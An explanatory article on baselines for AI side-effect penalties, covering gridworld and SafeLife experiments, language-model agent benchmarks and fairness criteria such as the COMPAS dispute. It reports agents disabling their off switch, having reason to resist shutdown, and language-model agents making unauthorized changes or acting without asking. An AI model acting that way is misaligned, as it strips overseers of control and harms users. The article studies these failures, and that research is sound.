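The vertical bars mean that both gains and losses count. The full method, attainable utility preservation, combines this measure with the stepwise baseline. At every step, it compares what the agent could still achieve after its chosen action with what the agent could achieve after a no-op. The designers don't have to list vases or boxes, because a broken vase lowers the score under every rule that involves vases. In the gridworlds, as few as five randomly drawn auxiliary rules were enough.

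### Which combinations passed

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in each gridworld. They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes per run and averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best by a hidden standard for what the designer wanted, so a careless choice of β does not explain any failures. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour the gridworld was meant to expose.

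| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only with γ = 1 | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only with γ = 1 and only losses counted | Pass |
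| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fail, or mixed if only losses count | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase. The penalised agents that failed in those environments scored 0, so the penalty had caused the interference in Sushi and the offsetting in Vase. The unpenalised agent scored 0 and needed correcting only in Box.

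One of the passes, unreachability with the starting-state baseline in Sushi, is accidental. The agent can never return to the starting state, whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Because the penalty never varies, it cannot influence the agent.

The table also shows that the choice of measure can hide a fault in the baseline. The agent can reverse its rescue of the vase by putting the vase back. When γ = 1 and only losses count, a reversible rescue incurs no penalty, so there is nothing to offset. With the inaction baseline, this version of relative reachability passed all three tests, as did the two stepwise combinations. But this version ignores every change the agent could undo, including an afternoon of rearranging furniture.

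Turner and colleagues tested the same choices by changing one feature of their method at a time, in five gridworlds they chose themselves. The complete method passed all five. With a starting-state baseline, the agent again interfered, blocking a pallet on its way to a human. With an inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. So two teams using different code agreed on the fault in each baseline.

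Their results also give a reason to penalise gains. In one gridworld, someone is about to switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch and carry on to its goal. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve compared with being switched off, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise it. When Turner and colleagues counted only losses, their agent disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline for both relative reachability and attainable utility. Counting changes in both directions fixed the problem, but they point out that it also increases the penalty for bringing about improvements that people want.

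The two papers report different results for the starting-state baseline here. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty combined with this baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. In the other paper, the agent disabled the switch under the starting-state version of attainable utility preservation.

### Effects that arrive later

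The simplest stepwise baseline misses effects that take more than one step to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, as it would be if the agent had not dropped it. From then on, the baseline also includes the fall, so the vase breaks there too and the agent never receives a penalty.

The invented vase case has the same gap. The vase is intact at step 3 whether the agent lifts it off the belt at step 2 or leaves it there. A comparison of the next step alone would therefore penalize neither the rescue nor putting the vase back. Both plans would score 1 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, and the agent would have no reason to choose between them. The scores in the table depend on looking ahead to whether the vase survives.

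Researchers look ahead with inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow from a given state if the agent did nothing from then on. The penalty compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline state. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks after a few steps in the first rollout but never breaks in the second, so the agent loses points as soon as it lets go.

The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary rule that gives 1 point for every step on which the agent is switched on, with later points discounted by a factor γ per step. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth γ/(1 − γ). If disabling it at once is compared with a one-step no-op, the penalty is only the difference,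 which is 1. If it were compared with shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the discount of 0.996 used in their experiments.

How far ahead to look is another choice for whoever writes the rule. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single later moment, nine steps into the episode, which would miss a vase that broke on the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all later steps. If *V*(*s*) is the value of a state on some measure, its rollout value is

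*RV*(*s*) = (1 − γ) · *V*(*s*) + γ · *RV*(*I*(*s*)).

The present state's value gets a weight of 1 − γ, and the rollout value of the state that follows if the agent does nothing gets a weight of γ. The comparison includes all effects, although those in the distant future count for little. The method needs a model that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing.

### When the agent should undo what it did

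With rollouts, an agent loses points for starting something harmful but has no reason to prevent the harm afterwards. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination. Once the car is moving, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. The agent loses points for the collision when it accelerates. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so the agent loses no further points for hitting the pedestrian and would probably lose some for braking.

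*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. Unless the agent closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. Using the penalties from the invented case, opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.2 because it dooms the vase. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the door open adds no further penalty, but closing it adds another 0.2 because saving the vase also changes its fate. The agent therefore scores −0.4 if it closes the door and −0.2 if it leaves it open. The inaction baseline gives the right answer because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had stayed at home, and closing the door in time restores that outcome without a penalty.

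Closing the door is offsetting, the same behaviour that looked perverse when the agent put the vase back on the belt. Vika explains that undoing an effect is bad when the effect is part of the task and good when it isn't. Saving the vase was the agent's task, but opening the door was only a way to get out. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of undoing, and the inaction baseline allows both. A starting-state baseline would avoid the dilemma but would introduce an incentive for interference.

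Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to specify which effects should last. The designer rewards the agent for every step on which the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue. If that reward is 1 point in the invented case, doing nothing scores 3, because the vase survives for three steps. Rescuing it and putting it back scores 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, and leaving it safe scores 10 − 1.4 = 8.6. The solution works whenever the reward for a step with the vase intact exceeds the penalty for it. It also requires the designer to know which effects belong to the task. Vika thinks this is reasonable, because the designer has to say what the agent should do, while a list of side effects would have to cover everything it should not.

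If the designer cannot write such a reward, the inaction baseline can restart from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline would be a world with the vase off the belt. Putting the vase back would cause five steps of deviation, from step 6 to step 10, and the penalty would cancel the whole point earned. Vika suggests this only for infrequent rewards that mark real success, because small rewards for progress along the way would keep moving the baseline. Her version adds rollouts at each restart so that the penalty still covers delayed effects.

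The inaction baseline also violates the Markov property, an assumption of standard training methods that the reward depends only on the current situation and not on its history. The stepwise baseline satisfies this assumption, but the inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed. Vika's remedies include drawing a single baseline state at random from the initial rollout, and computing one penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole plan with a rollout of doing nothing. A commenter named Flo asked how a penalty that depends on the whole plan could make training simpler. Vika answered that one could follow the plan for a random number of steps and compare the results, but conceded that this requires a complete model of the environment, while ordinary rollouts only require predicting what follows a no-op.

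### Objections to a baseline without values

Other commenters on the post doubted that any baseline could work without a specification of what matters. Stuart Armstrong wrote that a change from a living pedestrian to a dead one is bad, while a change from a pigeon on the road to one in flight is fine, and that a penalty has to represent the difference. Vika replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect. The deviation measure is meant to distinguish the two, since a dead pedestrian closes off far more options than a startled pigeon.

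Koen Holtman gave the example of a vehicle that must run over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about that choice, and he did not believe that anyone could reproduce them by adjusting the penalty for each loss of options. Vika agreed that designers would probably need some knowledge of such preferences, but she hoped that agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

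Alex Turner conceded more. He expected a count of the agent's options to fall short for ordinary side effects, because a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet never affects what the agent can achieve. He thought it might be enough for his main concern, which was stopping very capable agents from seizing power. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar observation about attainable utility preservation and the later future-task method, which protect the agent's own options. This is a serious gap for a rule about loans or jobs, because a scoring program has the same options whoever gets the loan.

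Adam Shimi raised the more basic objection that the baseline is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what ought not to. He asked whether an impact measure should evaluate the baseline before protecting it. Vika replied that the baseline only describes what happens by default, so that the agent does not lose points for effects it did not cause. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes the baseline in this literature as a way to measure impact, not a standard of good performance.

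Vika's reply is right about what the baseline is for, but it does not fully answer Shimi's point. A default can be terrible, and a penalty for departing from it discourages improvement whether or not anyone approves of the default. Her own solution to the offsetting problem relies on a task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty. The designer still makes the judgement Shimi wanted, but does so when writing the reward.

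Shimi also suggested comparing each possible next state with the present one, since killing someone is surely a bigger change than braking. Turner liked this but pointed out that if the agent is currently running and could avoid being switched off, letting someone switch it off would be an enormous change, so the agent would be heavily penalized for allowing it.

### After the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their first paper, but by October 2020 cases like the door had led them to change their minds. Their follow-up paper recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode. It also gave an exact definition of interference, under which the extra term for side effects creates an incentive to interfere if some plan scores better than doing nothing once the task reward is removed.

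The new method adds a reward for keeping future tasks possible. It compares the real agent with an imagined one that has done nothing so far, giving both the same future task. If the real agent needs *n* steps to finish and the idle one needs *m*, the reward is γ to the power of whichever number is larger. The real agent can lower this reward by making the task harder for itself, but it can never raise it above γᵐ, which it would get by doing nothing. The reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to interfere in a world without chance.

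The experiments supported this. In Sushi, an agent with the future-task reward but no baseline interfered in every episode, and one with the baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, as larger worlds require, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The network was less reliable at preventing side effects, reducing the average from 3 to about 1 in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

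Chance remains a problem for any inaction baseline. If a person entering the room knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should not interfere on the occasion when the person would knock it over, and should avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. This requires knowing what would have happened on each occasion, not on average. Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to find that out except in a simulation.

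Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation in a much larger world, the game SafeLife. Its coloured cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns, and nobody tells it to leave the green cells alone. On a task in which new cells also appeared at random, the penalised agent caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalised one and earned 111% of its reward. On three tasks without random growth, it caused about 28%, 63% and 75% of the side effects, and on the second of these it also earned less reward.

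The same experiments included a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the three tasks without random growth, this penalty matched or beat attainable utility preservation on side effects, but the agent earned less reward. On the task with random growth, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. So in a world that changes by itself, a starting-state baseline can keep an agent from doing its task as well as make it interfere with those changes.

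Turner and colleagues trained the successful agent with a stepwise baseline but graded it against an inaction baseline. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells were from the pattern they would have formed if the game had run without the agent. These choices are consistent because the stepwise baseline is meant to give the agent good incentives at every step, whereas an outsider uses the inaction baseline to measure the agent's overall effect.

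These experiments are old, and most agents that people deploy today are language models that use software tools. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of such agents in evaluations, for instance by having another model simulate the tools so that risky actions do no damage. *HarvestBench* (2026) traces its aims to the gridworlds, but it tests whether a language-model agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention.

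Recent work on AI agents still uses the stepwise comparison. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reuse the attainable-utility penalty for language-model agents, measuring each action against a cautious default such as deferring to someone else. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar comparison to insurance. It defines an action as having a side effect if the action changes a listed outside system, such as a ledger or a production database, compared with a no-op identified in the contract, and the agent cannot undo the change by itself within agreed limits of time and cost.

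## When doing nothing is harmful or cannot be defined

In a gridworld, an agent that takes a no-op stays on its square and nothing gets worse. Outside gridworlds, agents often control something that is already moving, or do work that people are waiting for. If such an agent did nothing, the result could be worse than anything the impact rule's author wanted to prevent. It is also often unclear what would count as doing nothing.

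### A car that nobody steers

Krakovna, in *Measuring side effects*, a set of slides about her early experiments, lists as an open question whether the stepwise baseline can work when the default outcome is bad, as it is for a car on a winding road. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain that a car on a highway will probably crash if the agent driving it does nothing. (An impact regularizer is a side-effect penalty.) The stepwise baseline has this problem at every moment, because it always compares the agent's action with doing nothing from then on. The inaction baseline avoids the problem if the car is parked when the agent starts, but not if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed.

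In a hypothetical case, a road has ten bends, and the car crashes at any bend where the agent fails to steer. After each bend, the rule compares the car's actual state with its state had the agent not steered there, and deducts 0.2 points if one is intact and the other wrecked. An agent that drives safely to the end therefore loses 2 points, while one that crashes at the first bend loses none. If the reward for arriving is less than 2 points, the agent scores higher by crashing.

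A measure that counts only losses removes this fault, since an intact car keeps more options open than a wrecked one. But the agent still isn't penalized for damage that a bad default would also have caused. For example, if the unsteered car would have gone through a farmer's fence, the agent can knock the fence down without penalty.

Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing, so in a rollout a robot that jumps can never prepare for its landing. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next.

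For a car, "no input" could mean letting the wheel go, holding it at its last angle or cutting the motor, and each would put the car in a different place. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined", and called this a possible obstacle to using her measures there.

### Never deployed, or deployed but idle

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a baseline that needs no definition of a no-op: the world in which nobody ever successfully switched the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let *X* be the event that the signal gets through and ¬*X* the event that it does not. Since either could happen, one can ask how probable any future is given each. They describe a possible world *w* by a very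 long list of readings, *V*, which might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

*R* = the maximum over all *w* of |*P*(*V*(*w*) | *X*) − *P*(*V*(*w*) | ¬*X*)|,

the largest change that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any set of readings.

Later researchers compared the agent with one that is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline differs from the never-deployed one because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. In the hiring example, the forecast of 24% was for a year without the tool. Suppose the company had installed and announced the tool but ignored its rankings, and the announcement alone had put off enough women to lower their share of hires to 23%. The actual share of 27% is 3 points above the never-deployed baseline and 4 points above the idle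 one, because the announcement lowered the share by 1 point and the rankings raised it by 4. A vendor who answers only for the rankings should use the idle baseline, but a regulator who wants to know the full effect of buying the tool should use the never-deployed one.

Armstrong and Levinstein would close this gap by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is active and any visible impact comes from its decisions. This doesn't help with a chatbot, which must be visible to be useful. They also note that a world in which the AI is never deployed is unstable, because if the signal fails, the designers will probably try again and soon have the AI running.

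A larger difficulty is that news of anything the AI did might spread and affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Any action could then fail to be low impact. Designers might start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reduce it step by step, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to acting dangerously.

One answer is to replace inaction with another baseline. For example, if the AI's job is to recommend one of a thousand stocks, a random selector makes the recommendation whenever the AI is off. Suppose the AI recommends the stock that goes on to do best. The random selector had one chance in a thousand of picking it, so this could have happened without the AI. The rule requires the world in which the AI picked that stock to resemble the world in which the selector picked it, so the AI can make a lucky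 outcome likely but should not change much else.

### Services that people already depend on

The gap between the two baselines grows as people come to rely on a system. Suppose a hospital's clerks used to fill 95% of nursing shifts on time, and the hospital replaces them with a scheduling program that fills 93%. If the program stopped today, only 60% would be filled on time.

| Baseline | Shifts filled at the baseline | Shift in percentage points |
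|---|---|---|
| The hospital never bought the program | 95% | −2 |
| The program stops today | 60% | +33 |

People could describe either baseline as "without the program". Under the second, the program gets credit for preventing a collapse that could happen only because the hospital depends on it. That makes it a poor baseline for judging the purchase, but the right one for deciding whether the program may stop tonight. Sadurski's argument about neutral countries, that a third party hinders nobody by behaving as expected, also applies here. The ward expects a rota, so withholding it would depart from what people had planned around.

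### Substitutes for inaction

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that is known to be safe and use it as the baseline. For the car, the policy might be to slow down, pull over and stop. They add that designing a safe policy takes time and is not always feasible, and that the baseline problem must be solved before anyone can use these penalties for tasks that need continuous control. Experts must also decide what counts as harm before they can call a policy safe.

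Another possible baseline is what a human would have done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. The forecast in the hiring example is roughly this kind of baseline, because without the tool the recruiters would have chosen people themselves. If nobody had ranked or chosen anyone, there would have been no hires and no women's share to measure. A human baseline counts the human's habits as "no change", including a driver's speeding or a recruiter's prejudices. It also requires a human who can still do the job, which is a problem for the hospital because it has let its clerks go.

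A better default would not solve every problem that Lindner and colleagues list. In chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a world very different from the one imagined under the default. A heavy penalty on that difference then stops the agent from acting, while a light one may fail to prevent real harm. The problem is worse for agents that predict better, because they foresee more differences.

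Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities. In their example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this decides a very close election. If each candidate had a 50% chance whatever the voter ate, the breakfast changed the winner but not the odds, so the penalty is zero. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach but knew of no working version in 2021.

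They also describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. It earns points for production and loses points for the mass of waste released compared with an idle plant. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A heavier penalty would lead the AI to shut the plant, and a lighter one would leave the risk of toxic waste. The same rule would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

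Lindner and colleagues also object to Vika's proposal for handling offsetting, which keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent for as long as the task's result lasts. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that follows from the work. Some tasks have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task, so that the agent may undo its other effects but not the consequences of reaching its goal. A large penalty could also prompt the agent to ask its designer for guidance.

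Sometimes doing nothing is harmful because of a threat the agent did not create. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth, which a low-impact AI would refuse to deflect because saving the planet is an enormous change. Their solution uses two AIs that each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each assumes that the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss anyway and supplying a correct coordinate to change little. The method relies on giving both AIs a false baseline, and it fails if they can find out about each other.

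### The present state as evidence of what people want

Leaving things alone often seems safe because people have already arranged them to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about a robot that arrives in a place where humans have been acting. Because the state of that place already reflects what they want, the robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing. This is a reason to use the present state, or what would follow from it without the robot, as a baseline. But the paper instead uses the state as evidence of people's preferences. A robot that can infer those preferences can avoid the changes people would dislike and still make the ones they would welcome.

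Their method assumes that a person, Alice, acted for *T* steps before the robot arrived. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates *p*(*s*₀ | θ), the probability, across everything Alice might have done, that she would have left the room in the state *s*₀ in which the robot found it. It then selects the θ that maximizes this probability and combines those preferences with the designer's reward.

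An unbroken vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, for illustration, that she has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which runs through the vase. If she did not care about the vase and chose at random, it would have survived with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If she cared, it would almost certainly have survived, so an intact vase is about a thousand times more likely in that case.

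Shah and colleagues compared the method with two penalties in small gridworlds:

| Test | Penalty for differing from the starting state | Relative reachability with an inaction baseline | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on Alice's usual route | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pick apples without instructions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
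| Put a battery in the train when the reward covers it | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Put a battery in the train when the reward omits it | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The starting-state agent immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. Both penalties treated using a battery as a side effect, while the new method inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run. The new method failed to protect the far-away vase because that vase would have survived whether or not Alice cared about it. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have taken her through that vase, and it then avoided the vase.

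The inference depends on knowing how the world works and how long Alice has been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that she likes apples if she has had little time, but not if she has had 100 steps. The method also misses preferences that are satisfied without any effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. A follow-up paper, *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), reproduced a particular skill from a single state in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

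Someone who applied the same reasoning to the hiring company could take last year's 20% as a sign that the company wanted few women. To avoid this, the method would need a model of hiring that can distinguish a preference from a shortage of applicants. Even a correct inference would reveal only the preferences of the people who did the hiring.

### Measuring a catastrophe against the baseline

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses the world without an agent as a standard of performance. Baseline value, *V*∅, is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent and the environment starts from its contemporary state, which is its state when the agent becomes available. People carry on with their lives in this imagined world, so the baseline includes the progress they would make by themselves.

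Performance below *V*∅ is detrimental, but a robot that knocks over a vase has not caused a catastrophe. The paper therefore adds a second reference point, orthogonal value, *V*⊥. This is the expected value of a sequence of states that is independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η from 0 to 1, performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

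*V* ≤ η · *V*⊥ + (1 − η) · *V*∅.

With η = 0, this covers any performance no better than having no agent. With η = 1, it covers only performance as bad as a world unrelated to what the designer wants.

In an example from the video game Minecraft, where players build with blocks, a human has spent a long time building a city when the AI arrives. A program that filled a billion cells at random from 440 types of block would almost certainly produce no city, but it would also be very unlikely to produce anything the designer detests, such as buildings shaped like giant spiders. Orthogonal value is therefore much better than the worst case, which would require an agent that set out to do harm. The paper is about agents that pursue some other goal and destroy the city as a by-product.

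In the paper's gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the contemporary state and 3.7 from improvements people would later make. An agent that froze everything as it was would therefore score 4.1, which is nearly halfway to orthogonal value (η ≈ 0.47). Measured against a starting-state baseline, the same agent would show no deviation.

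Because these values are averages over what might happen, a design with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 99% chance of changing nothing scores about 7.7, the same as a certain loss of 1%. Someone who fears the small chance of losing everything much more than the certain loss needs an additional limit on the chance of ruin.

### Whose benefits the contemporary state protects

These definitions use the designer's preferences, and the paper describes a catastrophe as one "from the designer's perspective". It compares misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest without meaning to harm the animals in it. If the designer cared only about timber, cutting down the forest would count as progress in the baseline.

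A designer who cares about everyone still has to combine their interests into one number. Suppose the designer adds up the values for two people, Ana and Ben. Present arrangements are worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, so the baseline value is 12, and the orthogonal value is 0 for both. If an agent destroys everything Ben has, the total falls to 10 and η is about 0.17, whereas if it destroys everything Ana has, the total falls to 2 and η is about 0.83. If it transfers Ben's 2 to Ana, the total stays at 12 and the agent has done no harm by this measure. The definition therefore protects people in proportion to what they already have, but does not protect the distribution between them. Recording a separate baseline for each person would reveal the transfer, though Ben would still have less to protect.

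The date of the baseline also matters, because a baseline set at the contemporary state resets each time someone deploys another agent. If a company replaces its hiring tool every year and each version lowers women's share by two points, every version passes a test that allows a five-point drop from the year before, but after five years the share has fallen by ten points. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar worry about a series of low-impact AIs that together have a large impact. A rule can guard against this by testing each version against the first baseline as well as the latest one.

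### Reference actions for language-model agents

Among researchers working on language-model agents in 2026, some have kept a default action for comparison and others have replaced it with a list of what the agent may do. Overman and Bayati keep a default, or reference action, and assume that it causes no loss. Their method becomes more cautious after a loss and less cautious after a safe action. If it is cautious enough, the agent always takes the reference action. This yields a guarantee for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. After *n* decisions,

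average loss ≤ α + (*c* + 1)/*n*,

where α is the target rate and *c* is the distance from the initial level of caution to the level at which the agent always takes the reference action, divided by the size of the method's adjustments. With a target of 5% and *c* = 10, the limit is 16% after 100 decisions and about 6% after 1,000.

The guarantee depends on having a harmless default, which the car lacked. If the reference action caused harm one time in ten, falling back on it could not keep the rate of harm at 5%. In text games with no way to do nothing, Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest ethical violations as the reference action and counted only violations beyond that number. The reference action then has zero loss by definition, even when every option harms someone. They acknowledge that choosing a baseline is hard in some fields, and that a limit on the long-run rate of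 harm is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* gives each software tool a label showing whether it only computes, reads data, writes data or does something irreversible. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. A program can check a record of the agent's actions against these labels without predicting what would have happened otherwise.

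*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's performance on the same task in two worlds, one with hazards, such as instructions from someone other than the user, and a twin without them. Across 16 models, the share of tasks completed correctly was 38.2 percentage points lower with the hazards. Because the agent is present in both worlds, the comparison measures how the surroundings affect its performance and cannot replace a baseline for measuring the agent's own effect on its surroundings.

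*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses permission as its baseline. Each of its 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks comes with a list of authorized changes, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. For example, a user who asks an agent to move one meeting in a series has not authorized it to cancel the rest. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models.

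For ambiguous requests, the list of authorized changes is empty. If two emails fit the user's description, the agent should ask which one to forward, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. An agent that never changes anything causes no collateral damage on any task, so a baseline of authorized changes, like a baseline of inaction, misses harm from failing to act. The benchmark detects most such failures by separately scoring whether the agent achieved the user's goal. But that score is pass or fail, so failing to warn a customer about an outage counts the same as failing to move a lunch.

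## Choosing a reference distribution for decisions about people

Decisions such as hiring and bail have no obvious no-op. An employer with ten vacancies will hire ten people whether or not it uses a ranking tool, and a defendant awaiting trial will spend the time either in jail or at home. Researchers who test tools for hiring, lending and bail therefore usually compare groups rather than ask what would have happened without the tool, for example by using the tool's treatment of men as the baseline for its treatment of women. In the one-line form of an impact rule, *p* is a rate for one group, *b* is the same rate for the other group, and the tolerance *t* is often zero.

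Most fairness criteria have this form. They differ in which members of the two groups they compare, and each comparison rests on an assumption about what the records show.

### Which people each criterion compares

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk, and two years later the court looks up which of them the police have arrested again. Three criteria use the resulting counts:

- Equal selection rates (also called statistical or demographic parity): the tool flags the same share of each group.
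- Equal error rates: the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share flagged among people who were not rearrested, is the same in both groups. So is the false negative rate (FNR), the share not flagged among people who were.
- Calibration: people with the same score go on to be rearrested equally often, whichever group they belong to. The version for a yes-or-no flag is predictive parity, which requires the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are rearrested.

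Requiring equal selection rates makes equality between the groups the baseline and ignores the arrest record. The other two criteria take the record as given, so if the police rearrest more people from one group, a tool can flag more of that group and still satisfy either criterion.

In the hiring example, if the company selected qualified men and women at equal rates, women would make up 30% of hires, matching their share of qualified applicants. If there were 300 qualified women and 700 qualified men, the company hired 18% of the women (54) and 21% of the men (146). The women's rate was therefore 86% of the men's, which would satisfy the American four-fifths rule of thumb. Error rates are harder to work out because nobody records how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

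Calibration can also hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%, and the rule is to detain anyone with a risk of 30% or more. The official uses black defendants' records to give them risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. All the scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet only black defendants are detained.

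### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS program scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

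Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. Northpointe found predictive parity in its own analysis, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. In the data that Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined, for example, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 were rearrested.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their figures right. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article by one of the researchers who later formalised the dispute, notes that they disagreed about how to measure racial bias, not about the data. ProPublica's baseline for a black defendant who did not reoffend was a white defendant who also did not reoffend, while Northpointe's was a white defendant with the same score.

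### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment could have satisfied both sides while the base rates differed. Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share who are rearrested. Out of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *N* · *p* · (1 − FNR) and wrongly flags *N* · (1 − *p*) · FPR. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

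FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, a base rate of 0.5 gives an FPR of 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.30, while a base rate of 0.3 gives 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7, or about 0.13. For 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

| | Group A | Group B |
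|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 150 | 90 |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 13% |

Chouldechova used Broward County records on 6,150 defendants, in which the base rate of recidivism was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a risk score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates for the two groups.

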